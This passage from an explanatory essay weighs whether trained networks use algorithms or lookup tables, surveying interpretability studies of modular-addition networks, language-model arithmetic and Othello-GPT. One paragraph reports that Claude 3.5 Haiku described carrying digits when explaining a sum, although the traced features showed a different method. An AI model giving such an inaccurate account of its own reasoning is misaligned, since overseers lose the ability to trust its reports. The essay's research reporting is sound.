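A relativist may conclude that none of these classifications describes the system itself. If the classification changes with the level of detail in the description, then "table" and "algorithm" may only reflect how people choose to view the system.

The best reply is that the question is incomplete until someone specifies a task and a level, but the answer is then a matter of fact. For the task of adding numbers of any length, one column at a time, the child uses an algorithm. Levesque's Book A, which has a separate entry for every list of numbers, has no such procedure at that level, and describing it differently doesn't give it one. For the task of adding two digits, the psychologists agree on the level but disagree about whether people use an algorithm or a lookup table, and they measure reaction times because they think one side is wrong.

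The reply works less well when nobody has specified the task. Intel's designers specified that the chip should divide, but a network's training examples may fit several tasks. The digit tables researchers have found inside language models raise both this difficulty and the question of level.

Predicting what a system will do can also require more than one level of description. Someone who knew only the Pentium's loop would have wrongly expected it to divide 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 correctly, while someone who knew only that 5 of its table's 2,048 cells were wrong might have expected an error in about one division in twelve, since each division uses the table 34 times. Coe and Edelman had to trace how the loop moves from one cell to the next to work out that errors are extremely rare and which divisors can cause them.

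## A small network that adds modulo 113

Coe could work out how the Pentium failed because its engineers had used a known method of division. Nobody chooses the method a trained network uses, but researchers have traced one small network's method almost as closely. The network adds modulo 113, which means it adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 58 + 67 gives 12, because 125 is 113 plus 12. Hours on a clock add the same way modulo 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock.

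There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs, few enough to test them all. The network receives each number as one of 113 separate symbols, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes just before 6. It has no symbol for 134, so nobody can give it an input outside the domain.

### A late jump in accuracy

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported in *Grokking* that small networks trained on tasks like this can memorise their training examples and then, much later, start answering all the others correctly. They called this delayed improvement "grokking".

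In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a single-layer transformer to add pairs of numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the other 8,940 or so. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%.

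A complete table would score the same, but the other 8,940 answers weren't in the training data, so the network can't have just copied them from there. In principle, training could have computed the missing answers and stored them one by one, much as De Man's program fills in an endgame table. That is far-fetched, but only examining the network's insides can rule it out.

### Numbers as angles

Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns numbers into angles. On a dial with 113 equally spaced marks, a pointer that starts at 0 and moves 58 marks and then 67 more stops at 12, which is 58 + 67 modulo 113. The network has the equivalent of five dials that turn at different speeds. On dial *k*, the pointer moves *k* marks for each unit, so the number *a* has the angle *w*ₖ*a*, where *w*ₖ = 2π*k*/113. The five values of *k*, which Nanda and colleagues call key frequencies, are 14, 35, 41,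 42 and 52.

1. For each input symbol, the network reads a stored list of 128 numbers, called an embedding, which contains the sine and cosine of the symbol's angle at each frequency.
2. The middle of the network combines the two angles. It approximates the identities cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
3. For every candidate answer *c* from 0 to 112, the last part of the network computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) at each frequency and adds up the results.
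4. The candidate with the highest total is the output.

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer, but at a single frequency some wrong answers come close. For 58 + 67, the candidate 20 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35, which eliminates it. The candidate 28 scores 0.994 and 0.961 at those two frequencies, but about −0.65 at frequency 52 (Nanda and colleagues print −0.56). If all five waves counted equally, the right answer would total 5 and no other candidate would exceed 2.6.

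No part of this procedure is specific to the pair 58 and 67. The network uses the same stored angles for 58 in 225 different pairs, and it combines the angles in the same way each time. Like column addition, though, the network contains small tables. One is the embedding. The network also has four attention heads, which move information from one symbol to another, and each head gives every symbol a score that Nanda and colleagues call "just a lookup table".

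### Removing the waves

To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's computation and measured the loss, which falls as the network gives more probability to the right answers. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the loss much worse, while removing everything except those five reduced the loss by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 units in the middle layer with simple formulas, each based on a single frequency, and accuracy did not change.

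The middle layer passes on its results along ten main directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. When the researchers blocked those ten, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 that a network would score by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

Four more networks, differing only in their random starting weights, learned the same method with three or four frequencies each, but the frequencies varied between networks. The 2024 paper *Modular addition without black-boxes* argues that the original analysis identifies what the middle layer produces but not how its units produce it. The paper explains the layer's computation as a form of numerical integration and supports this explanation with a formal proof.

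Nanda and colleagues also used the five frequencies to track how the network changed during training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its examples and didn't use those frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, its answers to the training pairs depended more and more on the frequencies, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low. The memorised part faded only after that, and accuracy on the other pairs jumped.

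Someone testing the network at pass 9,000 would therefore have concluded that it had only memorised, although most of the adding procedure was already there and the memorised answers were still interfering with it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that measures of this kind usually depend on hindsight, since researchers first analyse the finished network and then apply what they found to earlier stages.

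### Which length should count?

The size criterion is awkward here because the network is much larger than the lookup table. An answer from 0 to 112 takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.82 bits, so a table of all 12,769 answers takes about 87,000 bits. The network has just under 227,000 weights: about 132,000 in the middle layer, 66,000 in the attention heads, and the rest in the lists of numbers that represent its symbols. At 32 bits each, the weights take about 7.3 million bits, more than eighty times as much as the table. Even at one bit each, they would take more than twice as much.

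So if we measure the physical network, it fails the criterion badly. The five frequencies and the formula for the scores describe what it does in a few lines. But an even shorter program adds the two numbers and subtracts 113 if the result is 113 or more. Like the generator of the endgame tables, that program describes the answers without describing the network that produces them.

It is better to measure a description of the network's own steps, because that description predicts what happens when somebody removes frequency 35, and the shorter program does not. But the description is only approximate. The formula with five waves accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and an exact description would have to include the weights. Nobody has a principled rule for how much error to allow for the sake of a shorter description, so the size criterion is still vague on this point.

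Counting weights also doesn't distinguish memorisation from general addition, because the network had the same number of weights when it had memorised 3,830 pairs as when it could add all 12,769.

### Why more data favours the general method

The size of the weights does change. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, start from weight decay, a common training rule that penalises large weights. The network minimises

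total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × (sum of the squared weights),

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Once a network has every training pair right, it can still reduce the prediction loss by giving the right answers higher scores, but higher scores need larger weights. Varma and colleagues call a circuit, meaning a mechanism inside the network, efficient if it gets high scores from small weights. Training then shifts weight towards the more efficient circuit.

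A memorising circuit has to accommodate every additional training pair, so it should become less efficient as the data grows. A general circuit already handles the new pair, so its efficiency should stay the same. There should therefore be a critical amount of data above which the general circuit is more efficient. Grokking occurs because the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn.

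To measure the weights that memorising requires, the researchers trained networks on random answers, which have no rule to find. The weights needed for a given score grew with the number of training pairs, but not in networks that used the trigonometric method. Individual runs varied widely, though, and a few memorising networks were more efficient than the general ones.

The theory also predicted an effect nobody had reported, which Varma and colleagues named "ungrokking". They trained networks on all the pairs until they answered every one correctly, then continued training on a small, correctly labelled subset. If the subset was small enough, accuracy on the remaining pairs collapsed almost to zero. As predicted, the collapse came at the same subset size however strong the weight decay was. In another experiment, they trained 200 new networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, slightly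 above their estimate of the critical amount. At least six ended with middling accuracy, apparently with both circuits active at once, and one of these answered 83% of the test pairs correctly.

This lets Choi's test of growth apply to a network of fixed size, because the weights can get larger even though their number can't change. The measure also doesn't depend on how a human chooses to describe the network. But the theory is incomplete, as Varma and colleagues acknowledge, because other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay. The critical amount of data also seems to depend on the task. Nanda and colleagues' networks for modulus 401 never generalised from about 16,000 pairs, roughly four times the number that was enough for modulus 113.

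The case for an algorithm in Nanda's network comes from the analysis of its parts, because the late jump by itself is not good evidence of one. Varma and colleagues reproduced the jump in a simulation made of two lookup tables, one with the right answers to the test questions and one with wrong answers, whose influence on the output changed at different speeds. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it even in linear regression, which fits a line to data.

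### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and concluded that they use at least two different methods. The Clock is the method above, in which the two angles add up to a new position on the rim of the dial. In the Pizza, the network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions, which lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the line. At a single frequency, the scores for a candidate *c* are

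Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The extra factor in the Pizza is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums differ (8 and 10). With 59 marks, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are close to it, so a Pizza network needs several circles. Two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be farther from opposite on another.

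The method a network learned depended on its design. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention, down to the point where the attention heads weighted all inputs equally. Networks with strong attention tended to learn the Clock and those with weak attention the Pizza, with a sharp change in between. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy had circular embeddings. The others used arrangements such as lines and three-dimensional curves, which the researchers did not analyse in detail.

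Intact Clock and Pizza networks give the same answers to all 3,481 pairs, but their answers differ when the networks are damaged. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the embeddings to their three main circles, the Clock network still got every pair right, while the Pizza network's accuracy fell to 91.4%. With only one circle, the Pizza network's accuracy was 32.8%, and it failed completely on pairs separated by certain distances, as the extra factor predicts.

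### One method after all?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm, which it compares to the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the number to a group of candidates, and the two groups have one member in common. Since 113 is prime, it can't be split into smaller factors the way 91 splits into 7 and 13. But each frequency still gives high scores to a group of candidates, such as 12, 20 and 28 at frequency 14, and combining several frequencies leaves only one.

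They also prove how many frequencies are enough. Suppose a network adds up *m* equally weighted waves with randomly chosen frequencies. With a probability of at least ρ, the right answer will lead every other by more than δ*m* if

*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where *n* is the modulus. With ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough for a modulus of 113, close to the three to five that Nanda and colleagues found. Twelve are enough for a modulus of a million, whose table would have a trillion entries.

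McCracken and colleagues accept that the networks differ in their details, just as two programs can search a graph in the same order but store it differently. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) deny even that difference. They examined networks published by Zhong and colleagues and found that the signals entering the first layer of units form the same disc in both kinds of network, the shape expected of a Pizza. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

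That comparison is strong evidence that both kinds of network begin in the same way. It doesn't explain away the different results Zhong and colleagues got when they removed circles, because those results concern the networks' final answers. By Zhong's measure, the Clock network's scores also depended slightly on the distance between the two numbers, so the difference may be one of degree. Part of the dispute is about the level of description, as with Seiller's two versions of Euclid's method. Both networks use the same algorithm when described coarsely, but predicting how a damaged network will fail requires a finer description.

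### Proofs from the mechanism

If several descriptions fit the same network, it would help to have a test that doesn't depend on which one seems most natural. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) proposes one for a family of tasks that includes modular addition. Its method turns an explanation of a network into a program that examines the weights and computes a guaranteed lower bound on the network's accuracy. The baseline is trying every input, which gives the exact accuracy without any explanation. A good explanation should give a bound close to that accuracy with less computation.

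A computer can check all 12,769 pairs in moments, so nobody needs such a guarantee here, but the test is still relevant to the distinction. Unless a table's entries follow a pattern that a proof can use, proving the table correct means checking every entry. A network that reuses a few parts may allow a shortcut, like the one Edelman's proof used for nearly all the Pentium's divisors. As for the question about length, this suggests that a short description counts if it is accurate enough to support a short proof about the actual weights.

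*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) constructs idealised networks from cosine waves or square waves and proves that they almost surely add perfectly as the number of units grows without limit. This confirms that the method works, but it gives no guarantee for a trained network with 512 units.

### General over pairs, fixed to one modulus

The extrapolation criterion can't be applied to Nanda's network because there are no inputs outside the domain to test. Even the 8,940 test pairs were within the training support, since the researchers chose the training pairs at random from the whole set. Success on the test pairs demonstrates counterfactual coverage. The distinction between an algorithm and a lookup table doesn't help predict the intact network's answers, as Harwood's concession implies, but it does help predict what happens after somebody removes a frequency or continues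 training on fewer pairs.

The procedure is therefore general over pairs of numbers, but it can't handle another modulus. To switch the modulus from 113 to 109, an engineer has to change one number in the short program. In a table, only about half of the entries for numbers from 0 to 108 have to change, because sums below 109 stay the same. By this test the network is even more rigid than the table, because the marks on each dial are now 1/109 of a turn apart and every number except 0 needs new angles.

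The procedure for training such networks carries over to other moduli. Nanda and colleagues trained separate networks for 53 and 109, and these learned the same method with their own frequencies. In this respect they resemble the uniform family of circuits for addition. However, the networks for 53 never generalised with the original weight decay, so the researchers had to make it five times stronger.

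## How language models add two numbers in one step

Nanda's network only did addition. Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of learning to predict the next token, or piece of text, because some of the text they are trained on contains sums, prices and dates. Most tokens are words or parts of words, but many models also treat a whole number such as 226 as one token. Given "226 − 68 =", such a model can produce 158 as the next token in a single pass through its layers, without writing out any steps.

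Researchers have mostly studied this single pass in models released between 2021 and 2024. Their findings don't show how current systems add numbers when they write out the steps or call a calculator.

### Thousands of partial rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) concludes that language models do arithmetic using a "bag of heuristics", a set of partial rules that together determine the answer. The models neither follow a general algorithm nor recall memorised answers, according to the paper.

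The researchers examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, and described the smaller Llama in most detail. Each prompt had two numbers and one of the four basic operations, and for Llama no number or answer exceeded 1,000. To find which parts of the model mattered, they gave it a prompt such as 226 − 68 and replaced one part's output with its output for another prompt, such as 21 + 17. They counted the part as important if 158 became less likely or 38 became more likely. A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operation to the last position in the prompt, where the later layers of units computed the answer.

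To check that this circuit was complete, Nikankin and colleagues ablated everything else. Ablating a part means disabling it, which they did here by fixing its output at its average over all the arithmetic prompts. Let *S* be the right answer's score divided by the highest score that any answer receives. The faithfulness of the circuit is then

*F* = (*S*_circuit − *S*_none) / (*S*_model − *S*_none),

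where *S*_none is the value with every part ablated. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 means that it does no better than a model with nothing left working. The average over the four operations was 0.96. This is high, but faithfulness is only a stand-in for accuracy, since an answer with 96% of the top score still loses. The researchers also used only prompts that the model answers correctly, so the circuit explains its successes.

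In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough for high faithfulness. That makes 3,200 neurons for each operation over 16 layers. Roughly 45% of each operation's neurons were important only for that operation.

Many of these neurons respond to patterns that a person can recognise. One is active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to only one of the two numbers, for instance when it is even, and often pass information to later layers instead of supporting an answer directly. Nikankin and colleagues listed such rules and matched neurons to them automatically. They counted a neuron as following a rule if the prompts that activated it most overlapped by more than 60% with the prompts the rule covers. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 neurons followed at least one rule. The threshold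 is fairly generous, and the researchers acknowledge that their list reflects what humans can recognise.

This is clearly not a table of sums, because there are only 3,200 neurons and about half a million additions in which no number or answer exceeds 1,000, far too many for each to have its own neuron. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 contributes to thousands of subtractions, but it can't determine the answer to any of them alone because it supports 31 different answers.

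### Taking rules away

If the model adds by using these rules, removing one should mainly hurt accuracy on the prompts it covers. For each type of rule, Nikankin and colleagues set the output of its neurons to zero. Accuracy on the prompts covered by the rule fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, and usually fell less on other prompts. The model still got most of the covered prompts right because other rules also supported the answer. Some neurons also don't respond to some prompts that their rule should cover, so removing those neurons doesn't affect the answers to those prompts.

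In another experiment, they removed the neurons whose rules applied to a given prompt. This reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons with other rules. In Pythia, removing 25 matching neurons per layer left almost no correct answers.

Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The failed prompts had more matching neurons on average, so the mistakes don't seem to come from too few rules applying. But those neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support. With only 100 prompts and a slight difference, this is weak evidence about the cause of the errors, though it casts doubt on predicting failures by counting the rules that apply.

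The rules also developed differently from the method in Nanda's network, where accuracy jumped late in training. In Pythia, they accumulated gradually between steps 23,000 and 143,000. On average, neurons that kept the same rules until the end of training accounted for 79% of what the rules contributed at each stage. Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that the rules had replaced another method, though they didn't examine earlier stages, when Pythia was still bad at arithmetic.

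### Joining a rough size to a last digit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built an imitation of the model that replaces its neurons with 30 million "features", which are easier to interpret, and traced how these features influenced each other. They then tested their conclusions by changing the original model.

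To add 36 and 59, the model works along two paths at once. Some features estimate the size of the sum, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a total near 92. Others use the final digits, 6 and 9, to look up the sum's last digit, 5. Together, these results give 95. Lindsey and colleagues call the features that combine the two numbers "lookup table" features.

A narrow range for the sum and its last digit can be enough to identify it exactly, because numbers that end in the same digit are at least 10 apart. Suppose a machine stores which group of five each number belongs to. It puts 36 in the group 35–39 and 59 in the group 55–59, so the sum must lie between 90 and 98. The last digits, 6 and 9, add to 15, so the sum ends in 5, and the only such number in that range is 95.

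Larger groups are too coarse to determine the sum. If the model represents only that one number is in the thirties and the other is in the fifties, the sum could be anywhere from 80 to 98, so a last digit of 5 fits both 85 and 95. Choosing the wrong one gives an error of exactly 10. Column addition avoids this error by carrying the 1 from 6 + 9 = 15. Similarly, if the estimate for 226 − 68 is 150 to 180, a last digit of 8 fits 158, 168 and 178, so the model needs a narrower estimate to choose 158.

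For numbers from 0 to 99, the machine needs 20 × 20 = 400 entries for the pairs of groups and 100 for the pairs of last digits. Together, these 500 entries give the right answer to all 10,000 sums, though no single entry is enough to answer any of them. Each entry for a pair of groups is used in 25 sums, and each entry for a pair of last digits in 100. The design is simpler than the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose features overlap and respond to varying degrees.

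The feature for last digits 6 and 9 is active in many contexts other than plain sums. In one table of astronomical measurements, it helps the model predict that a period of 38 or 39 minutes, starting at minute 6, will end at minute 45. It is also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model dates the journal from 1960, so it has to add 36 to 1959 to get the year of publication, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

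The carrying machine reuses its entry for 8 + 7 in the same way, but over a narrower range of tasks. The swap is good evidence for the account because it changed the answer as the account predicts. The account is still incomplete, and Lindsey and colleagues say their methods give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to present successes.

When asked how it had got 95, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers found no sign of this procedure in the features that produced the answer, and suggest that the model had learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text. A system's description of its method is therefore poor evidence about which algorithm it uses.

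### A helix, and errors of exactly ten

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama 3.1-8B. They concluded that all three use a version of the Clock, the method small networks use to add angles. On the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J was right 80.5% of the time, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

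They found that the models represent a number *a* approximately by nine quantities: *a* itself, and

cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each value of *T* gives a circle on which numbers that differ by *T* share the same point. Combining a circle with a steadily increasing quantity makes a spiral, so the whole representation is called a helix. The circle for *T* = 10 gives the last digit, while the circle for *T* = 100 and the steadily increasing quantity give the approximate size.

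To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number and then inserted the helix for the right one. This raised the score of the right answer by up to 7.2 points, compared with 8.3 when they inserted the model's complete internal state for that number. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers' helices to the last position. Layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and the remaining layers turn it into an answer.

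GPT-J's mistakes fit this account well. Of the wrong numbers it gave, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Suppose the model scores each candidate by how closely it matches the sum on the four circles, with equal weight on each circle. The right answer scores 4. A candidate that is off by 10 matches perfectly on the circles for 2, 5 and 10, and scores cos 36° ≈ 0.81 on the circle for 100, so it totals 3.81. A candidate that is off by 1 totals only 1.12. A small inaccuracy is therefore much more likely to produce an error of 10 than an error of 1. The real scores are messier, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found that they also usually rise and fall with a period of 10.

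Forgotten carries don't seem to explain why GPT-J's answers are sometimes 10 too low, as 85 would be for 36 + 59. If they did, these errors would be especially common in sums whose last digits add up to 10 or more, but the researchers found no significant tendency of this kind. They conclude that GPT-J goes wrong when it converts the helix into an answer. GPT-J also tends to favour smaller answers, which would explain why errors of −10 are more common than errors of +10.

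Language models may use circles because adding sizes along a line is too imprecise to get the last digit right. GPT-J represents the numbers up to 99 very nearly as a line, with a fit of 0.997 out of 1. Yet adding along that line would get less than 20% of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J gets more than 80% right.

### Do the accounts conflict?

Nikankin and colleagues titled their paper *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, while Kantamneni and Tegmark say that GPT-J "implements an algorithm". The two studies have two models in common, so these descriptions cannot both be right if they apply at the same level.

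Much of the difference comes from the level of description. Kantamneni and Tegmark fit waves to each neuron's input, before the neuron's response is computed from it. Nikankin and colleagues look at the neuron's output. If a neuron's input rises and falls with a period of 2, and the neuron responds only to high values, it will look like a rule for even numbers. A neuron with a much longer period can look like a rule for a range. The last-digit and size features in Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly match the short and long periods of the helix. Zhou and colleagues reported a comparable split in 2024. According to *Close enough?* (2026), they found that some layers in a version of GPT-2 use long waves to estimate the size of the answer, while others use short waves for modular arithmetic.

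The accounts still differ over how the parts are organised. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered combination of rules, each adding support to an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe an intermediate result, the helix for the sum, which the later layers all use. They show that a helix for the sum can replace much of the model's internal state at the last position. They couldn't determine how the model makes this helix from the helices for the two numbers, but they suspect it uses trigonometric identities, as Nanda's network does. This unexplained step is the addition itself, and a large collection of partial rules could carry it out. So GPT-J might follow a short procedure at the level of whole layers and use such a collection for one of the steps.

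The helix for the sum explained less of Llama's behaviour than of GPT-J's or Pythia's, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified method. They allow that the Clock could be one of several methods used together. Nikankin and colleagues base their main results on Llama, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between the models.

Two papers from 2026 give more reason not to infer a model's method from how it represents numbers. *Convergent Evolution* reports that waves of this kind appear in every language model it examines, but that only some models arrange them so that a simple classifier can separate the numbers. Whether a model does so depends on the training data, the model's design, how it divides text into tokens and the learning rule. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* describes a Llama-3.2-1B model given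 extra training in arithmetic. At the point where the model answers, a probe could read the last digit of each number being added from its internal state, but the last digit of the sum was almost absent. So a model can represent the digits that Claude 3.5 Haiku's method combines without showing the result of combining them.

There is also evidence for other methods. According to *Close enough?*, Baeumel and colleagues found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that read a three-digit number as one token. This arrangement is closer to column addition than to the helix or the bag of rules. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) presents these findings together and describes a unified understanding of the process as an open problem.

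### Removing the weights behind memorised text

Another approach doesn't require identifying rules or waves. If a model stores its arithmetic in the same way as memorised passages, damaging its memory should damage its arithmetic too. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tested this on OLMo-2 7B, a language model whose training text is public.

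Researchers measured how sharply a language model's prediction error rises when its weights change in a particular direction, averaged over about 20 million tokens of text. The average is high when many texts depend on a direction and low when only a few do, however important the direction is for those few. The researchers then removed low-scoring directions from three of the model's later layers. This reduced the share of passages the model could complete word for word, in a set of memorised texts, from almost all to 3.4%.

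| Type of task | Accuracy after the removal, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, about three flocks of 20, 80 and 160 sheep, the altered model wrote exactly the same reasoning as the original but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Only the final addition, which the model did in a single pass, had failed. On a harder set of questions, its mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score hardly changed.

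The measure depends on how much of the text uses a direction, and most text contains no arithmetic, so even a perfect circuit for column addition could score low. A low score therefore does not show that the model memorised its sums. Merullo and colleagues recognise that the weights they removed might hold memorised problems, narrow rules or a precise and sophisticated mechanism like the helix. Their experiment shows that arithmetic depends on more specialised weights than logical reasoning does, but a specialised mechanism can still work for numbers in general. Testing whether it does would require measuring how many different sums use each direction.

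### When votes amount to an algorithm

A system can combine partial information to reach an answer and still have an algorithm. Nanda's network combines contributions from different frequencies, but these all come from one formula and together pick out the right answer for every pair. The machine with 500 entries also combines partial information, and it makes no mistakes between 0 and 99.

That machine needs a much larger table for longer numbers. For numbers up to 999, it needs 200 × 200 = 40,000 entries for pairs of groups, and each further digit multiplies this by about a hundred. The complete table grows at the same rate and is only about 25 times larger. The hundred entries for last digits never change, so part of the machine is general and the rest is a compressed table. A machine could avoid the growing table by adding approximate sizes directly, but it would have to keep its error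 below 5, which for ten-digit numbers means an accuracy of about one part in a billion. Column addition needs neither a larger table nor greater precision for longer numbers, because the carry is the only information each column needs from the previous ones.

So a heuristic ensemble amounts to an algorithm for a domain if a fixed set of rules, much smaller than the domain, supplies the votes and the right answer wins for every input. By this standard, none of the language models has a general algorithm even for two-digit addition. Llama 3.1-8B gets about 200 of the 10,000 sums wrong, and GPT-J gets nearly 2,000 wrong. GPT-J's errors are part of its procedure, as the Pentium's were, because its weights are fixed and the same prompt produces the same scores every time. This is true even if GPT-J adds correctly and only misreads the result. If the account of the helix is right, its procedure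 can fairly be described as the Clock with an unreliable last step.

"Heuristic ensemble" is a useful third label for systems with gaps like these, because an ensemble should make different mistakes from a table with missing entries or column addition with one wrong digit sum. In an ensemble, a wrong answer can win when it satisfies nearly all the rules that the right answer satisfies, so errors of exactly 10 should be common and errors of 1 rare. The label helps much less in predicting which sums will fail. Nikankin and colleagues' failed prompts had plenty of matching rules, and predicting that the votes would fall short required adding them up, which is the same computation the model does to answer.

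## Networks trained on Othello games and taxi routes

Researchers can test a language model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and count its mistakes. They can't test a network on every game of Othello, a board game that lasts up to 60 moves. Even with only three legal moves per turn, there would be about 4 × 10^28 possible games, far too many to store in a table or to test. Researchers therefore have to judge from a small sample how well a network's method works on games nobody has tried.

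In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who owns a square.

### A board recovered from lists of moves

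Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to continue games of Othello. Its training data consisted only of lists of squares, such as F4, in the order of play. Each of the 60 playable squares was a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate which squares were neighbours, and nobody gave the network the rules. After it was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top choice for the next move in new games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. For a network trained on about 112,000 championship games, the error rate was 5.17%.

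To check whether the network had memorised games, the researchers trained another network on 20 million games, none of which began with C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves. This excluded a quarter of the tree of possible games. The new network's error rate was still only 0.02% on games it could not have seen in training.

This directly measures counterfactual coverage, and it rules out a table of move sequences. However, training may have included some of the boards from the missing games, because different orders of moves can lead to the same board, as Li and colleagues point out. A collection of rules about small parts of the board would also pass the test, because such rules work as well after one opening as after another.

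The researchers then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the network's internal numbers. At the best layer, the probes were wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for a network with random weights. Simpler probes, which only take weighted sums of these numbers, were wrong at least 20% of the time, but they work much better if they distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's instead of black from white. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a re-examination of the same network, also finds the strongest evidence for an internal board when squares are labelled this way.

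Li and colleagues also altered the network's internal numbers until a probe classified one disc as a different colour. The network's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board, so it uses this information to choose moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and report that these models also learn the board layout. These experiments don't show how a network works out the layout, or whether its method is right for every game.

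### Rules for small parts of the board

In an interim report, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) looked for the method the network uses. Their best guess was that the network uses many independent rules, each about a small part of the board, but they could not rule out that it also uses a single short algorithm.

One rule concerns A4, on the left edge. If a player moves to A4 and the next two squares in the row, B4 and C4, are occupied, the network shifts its estimate of B4, C4 and D4 towards that player. This is often right, because the new disc must have trapped at least one other disc and the row is a likely place. But the move may have trapped discs along a diagonal instead, leaving B4 or C4 with the other player. The rule still applies in such cases and pushes the estimate the wrong way, so the network takes more layers to reach the right colours.

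Another set of rules picks out legal moves. Lin and colleagues count 1,036 patterns that make a move legal, each consisting of an empty square, a line of opposing discs and then one of the player's own discs. They found 610 neurons that detect groups of these patterns almost perfectly, each for moves on one square. Disabling such a neuron in the middle layers made its move 1.5% less likely on average. Disabling one in the last layer made the move 15% more likely, so those neurons suppress moves. The researchers suggest that this evens out the probabilities, because every legal move is equally likely in random games.

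Other neurons respond mainly to the number of moves so far. Corners are almost never legal early in the game and more often legal near the end, so the move number helps predict which moves are legal even without any knowledge of the board.

As in the language models' arithmetic, several rules usually contribute to the same answer, so the network outputs an illegal move only if too many of them are wrong at once. Lin and colleagues suggested that the remaining errors might come from rare situations that the rules handle badly, but had not tested this.

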